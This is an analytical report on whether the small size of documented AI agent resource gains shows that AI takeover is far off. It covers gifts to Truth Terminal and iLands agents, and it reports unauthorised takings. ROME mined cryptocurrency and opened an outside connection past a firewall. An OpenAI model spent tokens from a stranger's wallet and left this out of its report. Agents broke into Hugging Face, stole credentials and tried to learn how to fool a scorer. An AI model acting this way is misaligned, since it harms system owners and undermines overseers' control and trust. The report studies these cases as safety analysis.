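# Does the small scale of documented AI resource gains show that takeover is far off?

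## The argument from small gains and what it would have to show

AI agents are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or a cryptocurrency wallet. Some have come to control or direct money, computing power, account access, online followers and human labour. This report counts any such acquisition as a resource gain, whether people handed the resource over or the agent took it. People now cite the public record of these gains as evidence in an older dispute about whether and how soon AI systems could take over, meaning gain irreversible control over humanity's future. Some find the record reassuring because the amounts are mostly small and the agents lose them easily.

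An AI that struggles to earn 20 dollars does not look close to taking over the world, and some real cases involve even less money. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* relays the claim of a developer, known as Vechen, who told several leading models that their user had died. By his account, one of them opened a crypto wallet, sent about 40 sub-agents to look for income and won roughly 5 dollars in online contests within 30 hours. The Korean article says the agent stopped once he cut its internet and cloud connections, but the English words it quotes from him ("none of it worked") could also mean that the cuts failed.

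### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Documented gains, meaning those that a public source describes and others can check, are small.
2. They are fragile: most would end if one person, company or market withdrew its support.
3. Takeover needs far more than anyone has seen an AI system obtain.
4. If takeover were near, larger gains would already be visible.
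5. So takeover is far off.

This is a reconstruction. The writers who come closest to it each supply a part, and none of them sets out the whole.

Premises 1 and 4 are logically enough for the conclusion. If a near takeover would mean large visible gains, and there are no large visible gains, then takeover is not near. Premises 2 and 3 are the reasons for believing premise 4. If takeover requires a large stock of resources, and whatever agents acquire tends to be lost before it can accumulate, then an AI system on its way to takeover would first have to hold large resources for a long time, and somebody would probably notice. Without premise 3, there need be no such period, and a system could go from almost nothing to control without ever visibly holding large resources.

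Premise 4 also depends on a length of time that people rarely state. Suppose large gains must come at least *L* months before a takeover, and become public *d* months after they happen. If the public knows of none today, the earliest possible takeover is *L* − *d* months away. With an illustrative build-up of twelve months and a delay of three, that is nine months. Showing that takeover is decades away would require evidence that the build-up takes decades, which a total of dollars gained cannot provide.

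A more careful defender would treat premise 4 as a claim about probability. Its strength would then depend on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely we would be to see today's small gains if takeover were far off than if it were near.

### Resources, gifts and takings

One kind of resource converts only imperfectly into another. An agent with money can rent servers, but the server company may also require proof of identity. Followers are useful to an agent that can get them to donate or run errands. Account access can make money unnecessary. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, notes that they used stolen credentials. Wallet balances would not reflect the access they gained.

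It also matters how the AI system got the resource. Some gains are gifts, which people knowingly give to the system through donations, purchases or attention. Others are unauthorised takings, which the system makes without the permission of the owner or operator. Gifts mostly reflect how curious or generous people are, so they tell us little about what an agent could get from people who would refuse. To take something, an agent has to get past somebody's defences. The 5 dollars that Vechen's agent won was a gift, because the contests were meant for AI entrants. Some cases fall in between, such as when a client pays an AI believing it is a human freelancer.

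The claim that AI resource gains have been small is hardest to defend for computing power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) also describes a group of agents that took over part of OpenAI. "A big chunk" is imprecise, but premise 1 is still much safer as a claim about money and about holdings that last than as a claim about everything agents have ever controlled.

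### What "takeover" covers

News coverage often uses the word "takeover" for something much smaller than irreversible control. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could seize the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes this prediction and adds his estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ortutay writes that such an event might involve attacks on power grids, water, transport and banks. That would be a catastrophe, but if people cleared out the botnet a year later, it would not have been a takeover in the sense of premise 3.

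"Loss of control" is an even looser term. According to Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel defines it as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A single system could meet that definition even if the situation lasted only an afternoon. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) separates four kinds of event: breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of a test environment, escaping fully, and infiltrating an organisation from inside. He says the first two have happened and the last two are hypothetical but perhaps near.

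The resource gap, meaning the difference between what AI systems have been seen to obtain and what a given route to takeover would need, depends on which meaning is chosen. A botnet runs on machines that other people bought and still pay for. So someone could fully accept the argument from small gains about takeover and still have no reason to be less worried about Amodei's botnet.

### Who holds which part

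The best-known defender of premise 3 is Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist. He has held some version of the view since at least 2014, when Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* summarised an article of his that gave five reasons not to expect a machine-ruled future. Later, in his newsletter, Understanding AI, he emphasised physical resources. In a passage that a reader quotes in reply to him, he wrote that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them.

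Understanding AI returned to the point in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, its review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The review observes that chess players start with equal forces, so a small edge in intelligence can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies. As historical evidence, it cites Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, who helped the Allies win the Second World War but gained little political power because their ideas depended on resources that governments controlled. The review also predicts that people will have other AI systems to advise them, nearly as capable as the rogue one.

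The review grants that AI could progress fast enough over the next decade to make superhuman AI a serious question now. Even so, it questions how much an AI could acquire through intelligence alone.

Lee's case depends little on the gains being small, as shown by a reply under the earlier article that is evidently his, since it contains the phrase "my piece". He grants the AI a trillion dollars and virtual labour equal to a million workers, then asks how it would build an army. Large factories need permits, he argues, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Recruits will work out what they are making, and some will report it. A remote island would need ports and airports before it had a factory, and the American government would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops might produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. He concludes that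 any such group would be noticed and stopped long before it became a global threat.

If that is right, it supports premise 3 strongly and premise 4 to a degree, since it gives reasons why a military build-up would be visible. It also makes premise 1 unnecessary. If a trillion dollars is not enough for takeover, the difference between an agent with 5 dollars and one with 5 million hardly matters, so Lee could keep his view even if he read about far larger gains.

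His example also concerns only one route, building an army from scratch. In another reply he agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and his remedy is to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. If people did put AI in charge, they would be giving it the decisive resources themselves, and this might happen in plain view without alarming anyone.

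People who think takeover needs fewer resources can point to the war game described in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. The players shut the AI down internationally after a few months, but by then copies were hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that the AI would probably still find a way to expand its power. The game is weak evidence because its superintelligence was imaginary, as is Lee's trillion-dollar AI.

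The technology news site TechCrunch adds a more practical point to the argument in a report relayed by the Albanian outlet Albeu. The report covers self-replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers. Some systems have done this under controlled conditions, but to keep going outside the laboratory they need lasting access to servers and a lot of processing power. Researchers told TechCrunch that getting and paying for these remains an important obstacle. Renting a server usually requires a way to pay and sometimes an identity check.

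Part of the support comes from RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built at Britain's AI Security Institute. It divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out a model's files, installing the model on other machines, and keeping it running there for long periods. The five leading models in the original study posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the components. The institute says it used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a real bank or cloud provider would respond.

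The same TechCrunch report also gives reasons for concern. In a laboratory test by the research group Palisade Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed the self-replication task in 81 per cent of attempts, against 6 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside systems already built to run powerful models, such as an AI company's own. An agent there would not have to pay for servers. Playtech's Romanian article *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* also denies that the cost of servers is an absolute barrier, since an AI could use compromised machines or resources that people offer it.

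So TechCrunch's obstacle is real, but it is an obstacle to one thing, an agent that must rent its computers honestly and keep them.

### Three conclusions that run together

The claim that no AI holds great resources now is the most modest of the three. It depends on premise 1 and on the assumption that the public record is close to complete, but not on premises 3 and 4. Even if it is true, it doesn't show whether an AI will hold great resources next year.

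The claim that today's AI could not acquire great resources even if it tried is about ability. Small gains support it only if the agents in the record were really trying, with capable models and room to act. Often these conditions were not all met. OpenAI described its agents' actions in the Hugging Face incident as a by-product of attempts to solve cybersecurity evaluations. An agent looking for test answers may ignore money it could have taken. Premise 2 supports the claim a little, because an agent that cannot keep what it gets will not grow rich, but tests such as RepliBench are more direct evidence of ability than a list of incidents.

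The forecast that takeover is years or decades away needs all four premises, and it needs the build-up to last that long. People can accept the modest claims without accepting the forecast. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Page quotes Watkins, an expert who considers self-replication probably less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen credentials, but also calls it a warning about where those threats are heading. The ranking concerns present priorities, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a prediction that takeover is far off.

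### Three replies

The selection reply to premise 1 is that public cases are an unrepresentative sample. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) illustrates this worry with volunteers who kept finding more sites where agents had gathered.

The concealment reply to premise 4 is that a capable misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would hide its gains from anyone able to stop it.

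The trend reply is also an objection to premise 4, but it concerns timing. Capabilities may grow so fast that large gains appear only shortly before a takeover. In *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'*, Wright (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that self-replicating AI could be months away, but notes that the experiments behind the claim had lax security.

None of these replies directly challenges premise 3. Lee could accept that the record is patchy and that AI is improving quickly, and still ask where the army would come from. Concealment would be a bigger problem for his answer, which depends partly on somebody noticing the factory.

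## Money, followers and help that people gave to AI systems

People have given cryptocurrency to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. At their peak in 2025, its wallets had a quoted value of at least 50 million dollars. This case challenges the view that documented gains are small.

### How Truth Terminal got its money

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, made Truth Terminal in 2024. He had been letting copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talk to each other in endless loops, and some of these conversations produced a mock religion based on an obscene internet image. According to *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*, he then fine-tuned (further trained) one of Meta's Llama models on about 500 of the strangest conversations and a paper on AI-made religions that he had written with Claude's help. He connected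 the resulting bot to X on 17 June 2024. By October 2025 it had nearly 250,000 followers, according to Walker's BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire*.

The first money came from Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In July 2024 Ayrey posted an image of what the bot said it would do with 5 million dollars, and Andreessen noticed it. In a public exchange with him, the bot asked for money for hardware, technical support and a "stipend" for Ayrey. Andreessen sent 50,000 dollars in Bitcoin to Ayrey's own wallet and later called it a grant with no strings attached. Ayrey claims that before sending the money, Andreessen checked with him in private that the bot was truly autonomous. Andreessen did not answer the BBC's request for comment.

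Much larger sums followed in October from a coin that Ayrey says neither he nor the bot created. On the evening of 10 October 2024, the bot posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, an anonymous account sent it a link to a brand new memecoin (a cryptocurrency built around a joke or trend) named after the species, GOAT for short. Two hours after that, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin, and it did so within twelve minutes. Walker adds that Ayrey asked several times, looked through the bot's possible answers, and approved the post because all of them endorsed the coin.

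Traders then sent GOAT and other coins to Ayrey and the bot without being asked, and they had a commercial reason to do so. People who invest in a memecoin often give a large amount of it to the public figure it is based on, hoping that person will promote it and raise the price of the coins they kept. Early on, such a gift costs the sender very little. In *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024), a video from Andreessen's firm, a16z, a speaker says GOAT had "no underlying value" and had gone from nothing to 300 million dollars in four days. A month after its launch, it was worth over 1 billion dollars.

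Accounts differ on how much of this the bot did itself. The reconstruction describes it as posting autonomously, but Walker reports that it cannot post without Ayrey's input. Ayrey chooses among candidate posts and prompts the bot for alternatives if it is about to post something horrible. Walker's version is easier to believe because it comes from Ayrey, who benefits from the bot's reputation for independence and has little reason to play it down. Ayrey does say that the bot in a sense leads him, and that he tries to pick whichever answer best represents its intent.

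Truth Terminal controlled its money only to the extent that Ayrey chose to act on its outputs, so on a strict reading of the definition it may never have made a resource gain. Someone who thinks small gains show that takeover is far off could exclude the case for this reason. That seems to me a fair reading of the definition, but they then can't also cite the later fall in GOAT's price as evidence that AI systems lose what they gain.

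### What 50 million dollars in tokens amounts to

Walker gives two figures for the wallets' peak value, about 50 million dollars in one passage and more than 66 million in another. They might refer to different days or different sets of coins. Even if the peak were settled, we could not tell from it how much money the bot, or Ayrey, could have spent.

An accurate headline about a half-billion-dollar coin can give readers almost no information about the wealth of a bot that holds some of the supply. If the bot's wallet contains 1.93 million GOAT when one GOAT costs 0.52 dollars, the quoted value of its holding (the number of coins times the price) is about 1 million dollars. The coin's market value is the price times the number of coins in existence. If there are a billion coins, that is 520 million dollars, and the wallet holds about 0.2 per cent of it.

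Cash is a third sum, and it depends on who is buying. Many memecoins trade through an automated pool that contains some coins and some dollars. In the simplest design, the pool sets its price so that the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars stays constant, and each coin that someone sells therefore lowers the price of the next. If a holding has a quoted value of *V* and the pool contains *D* dollars, selling the whole holding at once brings in

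*V* × *D* / (*V* + *D*)

before fees. Suppose the pool contains 5 million dollars, a figure I have made up for the example. The wallet quoted at 1 million would fetch about 840,000 dollars. A wallet quoted at 50 million would fetch only about 4.5 million, and no wallet of any size could get more than the 5 million in the pool.

Someone who sold slowly would get more than this, because new buyers arrive over time. But selling slowly is also risky when the coin's whole appeal is that a famous bot likes it, since buyers may leave once they see the bot's wallet selling. According to Walker, GOAT's market value later settled at around 80 million dollars. With a billion coins, each would be worth 8 cents, and the value of the wallet of 1.93 million coins would have fallen to about 154,000 dollars. Walker doesn't say how much the real wallets' holdings were worth by October 2025.

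So Truth Terminal never had the full 50 million to spend. But even a tenth of it would be a million times what Vechen's agent won in its contests, which makes Truth Terminal an exception to any claim that AI systems have only ever received small sums.

### Agents that have to pay for their own computing

The agents on iLands handle much smaller sums. PawLogic, a San Francisco company, launched the platform in July 2026. Anyone can use it to create an AI agent with a name, a picture, a memory and a balance of "tokens", which are computing credits, not cryptocurrency. Thinking, sending messages and using tools all use up tokens. According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), an agent whose balance runs out goes dormant but keeps its history and assets, and agents keep what clients pay for their work.

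Kaixin Tang, the founder, gave the basic numbers in a post on X. Smith (2026), a journalist whom the agents had been emailing, reproduced the post on 10 September. A thousand tokens represent about $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend an average of about 230 a day, or 23 cents, so the starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days without other income. At the time, 173 of the more than 27,000 agents had run out of tokens and were in what the company calls Deep Rest, from which they can recover.

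Tang posted the number 173 on 21 August, according to the post's identification number, in which X encodes the time of posting. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) links to the post. Dagens PS, a Swedish business site that takes the number from the science site IFLScience, dates it to September. The post appeared less than four weeks after the launch, when many agents would still have been running on the tokens they started with, so a dormancy rate of 0.6 per cent at that point is very weak evidence of whether agents can support themselves.

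Later counts of active agents are a bit more informative, though they all come from the company. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* gives more than 81,000 for 25 September, and Dagens PS gives more than 89,000 for early October. Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna*, a Croatian journalist's account of raising such an agent, gives more than 90,000 some days later. The company's home page, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*, showed 77,508 on 23 October. The page counts an agent as active if it is in normal or low-power mode, so many agents going dormant could explain the drop of more than 12,000. Users may also have deleted agents, or the company may have changed how it counts.

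The agents are best known for emailing strangers. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) quotes an email from an agent called Yun, which had spent two weeks trying to earn its first 20 dollars outside the platform. One publication's mail system had bounced Yun's pitch, another had a policy against AI-written submissions, and Yun's paid listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. Another agent, Wren, offered a local newspaper, The Long Island Advance, 700 words on the boundaries of the village of Patchogue for 75 dollars. Dagens PS relays the newspaper's report that Wren's log for 29 September recorded no earnings and enough resources for five more days.

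At the average rate of spending, five days of resources cost a little over a dollar. The 75 dollars would have kept Wren going for most of a year, and Yun's 20 dollars would have lasted almost three months. These agents failed to meet a very low threshold. According to Tang, the company covers much of the computing cost, which makes the threshold lower than it would be in an open market. Inc. Russia reports that Tang told Nature that users buy about 80 per cent of the agents' tokens. Outside earnings can therefore make up at most a fifth of the total, and free starting balances probably account for some of that fifth.

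The agents earn little partly because of what they sell. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026) lists offers to fact-check an article for 20 dollars, to describe what street-view pictures show and to explain what an AI agent is. One agent sent Koebler and Maiberg a story tip with the subject "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying". Tangermann points out that a website that wanted AI-written articles could get them from ChatGPT for free. If an agent sells only what its underlying model can do, and the customer can rent the same model, even a very capable agent cannot charge much more than the rent. In that case, low earnings partly reflect competition, and we shouldn't read them as a direct measure of skill.

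It is also unclear to what extent the agents started begging on their own. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, told Koebler and Maiberg that he had received about 40 of these emails in a week, most of them asking for money in some way. Tang apologised to him and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. That may be true of each email, but people set the agents up. The company also gave the agents a way to contact strangers and a balance that falls whenever they act, so it is not surprising that they asked for money.

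### The ones that found customers

The iLands home page features 20 agents and gives prices for a few of their sales. One agent licensed the rights to a two-song series for 100 dollars, and another won a 105-dollar contract to make a business easier to find online. A history of the Hoosac Tunnel and a bassline for somebody's song earned 25 dollars each. One buyer paid 20 dollars for a Dungeons & Dragons adventure priced at 13. The company chose these successes from tens of thousands of agents, so the typical agent has presumably earned less.

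The best-documented success is an agent called Pip. On 9 September it emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, looking for small paid jobs. The Greek business site Newmoney relays the company's account of what happened next. Shevlin posted the email on X, where a user offered Pip a job for 20 dollars. A day later another user paid 50 dollars for a description of what it is like to exist as an AI agent. Another agent, Zack Addy, wrote to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the letter. iLands now lists Zack Addy as its earliest verified earner of US dollars. Both agents benefited most from having a well-known person share their message with his audience for free.

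People also give AI systems their time. *My pitch for the AI Village* describes a public project in which four agents worked together for two hours a day. Over 64 days they organised a fundraiser and then an event in San Francisco to celebrate a piece of interactive fiction they had written, which 23 people attended. Agents without bodies need this kind of human help, but it takes little persuasion to get two dozen people in San Francisco to come to a party and meet some AI agents. The turnout is therefore weak evidence that the same agents could recruit workers for something dull or dangerous.

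Paying people is a step beyond receiving money from them, and there is little documented evidence of AI systems doing it. Truth Terminal asked for a stipend for Ayrey, which would have made him something like its employee, but Ayrey himself later hired a team for the project. PawLogic emphasises that its agents can split up a job and hire one another. Hiring other agents on the same platform lets an agent get more computing done, but doesn't give it anyone to do physical work.

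### Do gifts measure curiosity or ability?

Gifts to AI systems seem to depend more on novelty than on ability. Truth Terminal ran on a 2024 model that Ayrey had trained on jokes and mysticism, and its wallets reached tens of millions of dollars on paper. The iLands agents run on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, in many cases two years newer, yet most of the agents that reporters have described could not get 20 dollars. Gifts per agent fell sharply even though the models had improved. Truth Terminal was nearly alone in 2024, whereas the iLands agents compete with tens of thousands of others for the same people's attention. Pip received 50 dollars for describing its own existence, a payment that seems to have been made almost purely out of curiosity.

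The comparison is imperfect because Truth Terminal benefited from a speculative craze, and a popular account on X is a better way to raise money than an email to a busy journalist. Ability also plays some part. Thousands of bots post on X, and Truth Terminal was funny or strange enough for people to follow, although Ayrey chose among its drafts and deserves some of the credit. The people who bought the tunnel history and the website work seem to have wanted the work itself.

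Profit, more than curiosity, motivated the biggest gifts. The traders who sent GOAT wanted an endorsement that would raise the price of their own coins. Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, told Walker that the project points to a future use of such tools, "to convince people to send their owners money". I think gifts measure what people want from an AI system, whether that is amusement, profit or the feeling of having helped, and only loosely measure what the system could get from people who wanted nothing from it.

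This weakens the argument from small gains, because Yun's lack of orders is poor evidence that today's agents are weak. Truth Terminal's millions are equally poor evidence that agents are strong, so the most tempting reply to the argument fails too.

### What makes these gains fragile

Truth Terminal depends on others for its money and followers. Ayrey controls its wallets and posts. X could close its account, which would cost it its followers. Buyers of GOAT could lose interest, and they mostly did. The Bitcoin grant is slightly more secure because Andreessen cannot take it back and Bitcoin's price does not depend on the bot, but Ayrey held that too.

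The tens of thousands of agents on iLands have separate balances and customers, but this doesn't protect them from a shutdown because they all depend on one company, PawLogic. It could end their activity quickly by closing the platform, or more slowly by no longer subsidising the computing. An agent's token balance is a credit with PawLogic, so it would probably be worth little or nothing if the company were gone.

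But the people who could take away an AI system's gains may not want to. In October 2024 hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account after impersonating him to the company that managed his web domain. The bot's account and the wallets were safe, and Ayrey's team moved the assets to a more secure wallet. He has since set up the Truth Collective, a planned non-profit that would own the wallets and the bot's intellectual property until the law allows AI systems to own things themselves. If it works, no one person could take the money.

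This loyalty also appears on iLands, on a smaller scale. The Croatian journalist asked colleagues, friends and her brother to sign up with an invitation code so that her agent could stay active longer, and complained in print that some of them refused. One featured agent co-founded a mutual-aid network for agents whose users have abandoned them.

Premise 2, that documented gains are fragile, is therefore true of every case here in that somebody could end each gain. It is less clear that anybody would. Ayrey has money, followers and a career that depend on Truth Terminal, and someone in that position might tolerate a lot of odd behaviour before shutting it down. A keeper who pays attention can still stop the system once its behaviour becomes alarming, so this reluctance matters less for takeover than it first seems to. It matters more if the keeper is making money and would rather not look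 closely.

The table lists the main cases.

| Gain | Amount | Who started it | Human help | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal's grant (2024) | 50,000 dollars in Bitcoin | Andreessen, after the bot asked for funding | Ayrey built the bot and received the money | Ayrey |
| Truth Terminal's memecoins (2024–2025) | Peak quoted value of about 50 or 66 million dollars | An anonymous account that promoted GOAT, then traders | Ayrey asked for and approved the endorsement | Ayrey, or buyers of the coins |
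| Truth Terminal's followers (October 2025) | Nearly 250,000 | Ayrey | Ayrey chooses among the bot's drafts | Ayrey or X |
| Yun (September 2026) | No orders in 26 days | An iLands user | Subsidised computing | PawLogic |
| Wren (September 2026) | Nothing earned, five days of resources left | An iLands user | Subsidised computing | PawLogic |
| Pip (September 2026) | Jobs for 20 and 50 dollars | An iLands user | Shevlin posted its email to his followers | PawLogic |
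| Largest sale with a price on the iLands home page (October 2026) | 105 dollars | An iLands user | Subsidised computing | PawLogic or the client |
| AI Village event | 23 guests | The project's organisers | Organisers supplied the computing | The organisers or their funders |

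## Computing power, funds and access that AI agents took without permission

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had also taken resources without permission, including time on graphics processors, tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet, and access to servers at two companies. Each time, developers were still training or testing the agents.

### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

ROME is an open-source programming agent built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' technical report, describes the incident in a few paragraphs. The developers were training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep the agent's programs away from other systems. The report doesn't identify the tasks ROME was attempting during the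 incident.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised severe alerts about the training servers, which were probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn new coins. The developers traced the traffic to ROME, which was mining on graphics processors they had reserved for training. ROME had also connected an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, using a type of connection that can let an outsider control the machine despite the firewall. Hindustan Times mentions only "attempts" at mining, but the developers write that the mining diverted computing power from training and increased their costs.

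The developers don't report how much money was involved, how many processors were used or how long the mining lasted, so nobody outside the team can work out what it was worth. They probably lost more in processor time than anyone could have earned in coins, because mining on graphics processors has paid poorly since 2022, when Ethereum, the main coin mined this way, ended mining.

It is also unclear whether the mining produced any coins and, if so, what they were for. The developers don't mention a wallet, and an agent gains nothing by mining into a stranger's wallet. They also don't say when the mining stopped. In response, they sorted the unsafe behaviour in their logs into categories and created training examples in which an agent handles similar situations safely.

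The developers have good evidence that ROME did this but very little evidence of why. At first they suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times across several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the developers found in the logs that ROME had started the steps that led to it. The task prompts contained no request for mining or the outside connection, and the tasks required neither.

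The developers explain these actions as "instrumental side effects" of using tools freely under reinforcement learning. An instrumental action is a means to some further end. Money helps with almost any end, but the evidence doesn't show that ROME had begun to seek money for itself. The developers quote no reasoning by the model about money, and if mining didn't help with the task, it is unclear what end it served.

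There are less alarming explanations for ROME's cryptocurrency mining. Its training data drew on terminal sessions from developer forums and on code from more than 20,000 repositories. Intruders often install mining programs on servers they hijack, so ROME may have reproduced a familiar series of commands. It may also have installed a software package with a miner hidden inside. The developers report no experiment that would distinguish between these possibilities.

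### Fees from someone else's test wallet

On 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a coding assignment to update a prototype of a crypto trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network where running code costs a fee in test tokens. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the prompt gave the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens.

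The model first tried to get free test tokens from services that give them to developers. When that failed, it searched for wallets whose recovery phrases, the words that unlock a wallet, were public. It checked 362 addresses, found one with enough tokens and used it to pay the fees. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* (2026) adds that the model moved none of the tokens to another wallet.

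Test tokens have no market value. According to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*, OpenAI removed the amount from its published account of the case, and nobody has identified the wallet's owner. Paying the fees let the model finish its assignment, but it left the payment out of its final report. OpenAI found the case in a later audit and has since added safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar runs.

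Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* includes extracts from the model's reasoning. They contain a question about whether using the funds is ethical, then describe the funds as "effectively abandoned" and the tokens as valueless. OpenAI objected that the model used its own judgement about harm in place of the owner's permission, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

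The model noticed that it might lack permission to take the tokens, then justified going ahead anyway. This doesn't show that it would have taken real money on the main Ethereum network, as an argument relayed by Free Press Journal claims. One of the model's two reasons for going ahead was that the tokens were worthless, which would have been false on the main network. Thieves would also probably have already emptied any wallet there with a public recovery phrase.

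### Hugging Face's servers and credentials

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

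OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote with one from the safety group Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

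Based on OpenAI's report, the table lists the main systems that agents controlled before, during and after the attack. A cluster is a group of machines that one piece of software manages together.

| System | Owner | What agents could do | When (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package server, which supplies agents with software | OpenAI | Change settings as administrator and run commands | 26 June to 4 July |
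| Rented computing environment at the cloud company Modal | A Modal customer | Run commands and relay traffic | From 9 July |
| Storage account at an unnamed company | A user of that company | Store files and stolen credentials | 9 to 13 July |
| Dataset servers | Hugging Face | Run commands on 41 workers, with full control of at least one machine | 11 to 13 July |
| Two clusters | Hugging Face | Use administrator-level access to one and start a privileged program in the other | From the night of 11 July |
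| Private code | Hugging Face | Download four repositories and propose a change to one | 13 July |
| Package server, after a rebuild | OpenAI | Act as administrator again | From 13 July |
| Research cluster | OpenAI | Act as administrator and read 956 stored secrets | 19 July |

The agents also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. OpenAI's summary describes the agents as having the equivalent of administrator access to a Hugging Face cluster, but a more detailed passage describes that access as read-only. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published within days, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with the company's public models.

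How long the agents controlled Hugging Face's systems depends on the starting point. They first ran a command on one of its servers at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and the last action that Hugging Face recovered came 46 hours later, at 14:14 on 13 July. Hindustan Times reports roughly two and a half days, which fits a start early on 11 July, when a server first leaked secrets to an agent. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) includes an extract from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The reconstruction covers a longer period because it includes the agents' earlier use of other people's systems to stage the attack.

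Agents also directed one another's work. One agent, which used a name beginning with PHASEONE, gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. OpenAI paid for the computing used in all this work, which nobody there had assigned. The cost is not public, but METR used about $400,000 worth of model credits just to investigate what the agents had done.

Nobody has published a price for the rest either. Renting 41 ordinary workers for two days would cost very little. The private code and the credentials were worth far more, but mainly to someone who meant to sell or exploit them.

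The agents had already found a way to compute the flag for any ExploitGym task, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by a forbidden route. They looked on Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated with the flags they already had.

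OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents were looking for solutions online and "successfully completed" their objectives. METR found no general method of fooling the scorer by 13 July. METR's account of the motive is probably better because it drew on the reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, although the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes.

Many of the attacking agents stopped at almost the same moment around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not discover. Hugging Face then ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off access. OpenAI later stopped all use of the main model and locked its files away.

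### Did OpenAI lose a large part of its computing infrastructure?

Hindustan Times gives a fuller quotation of Russell's claim about a "big chunk" of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He says agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face, then "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well".

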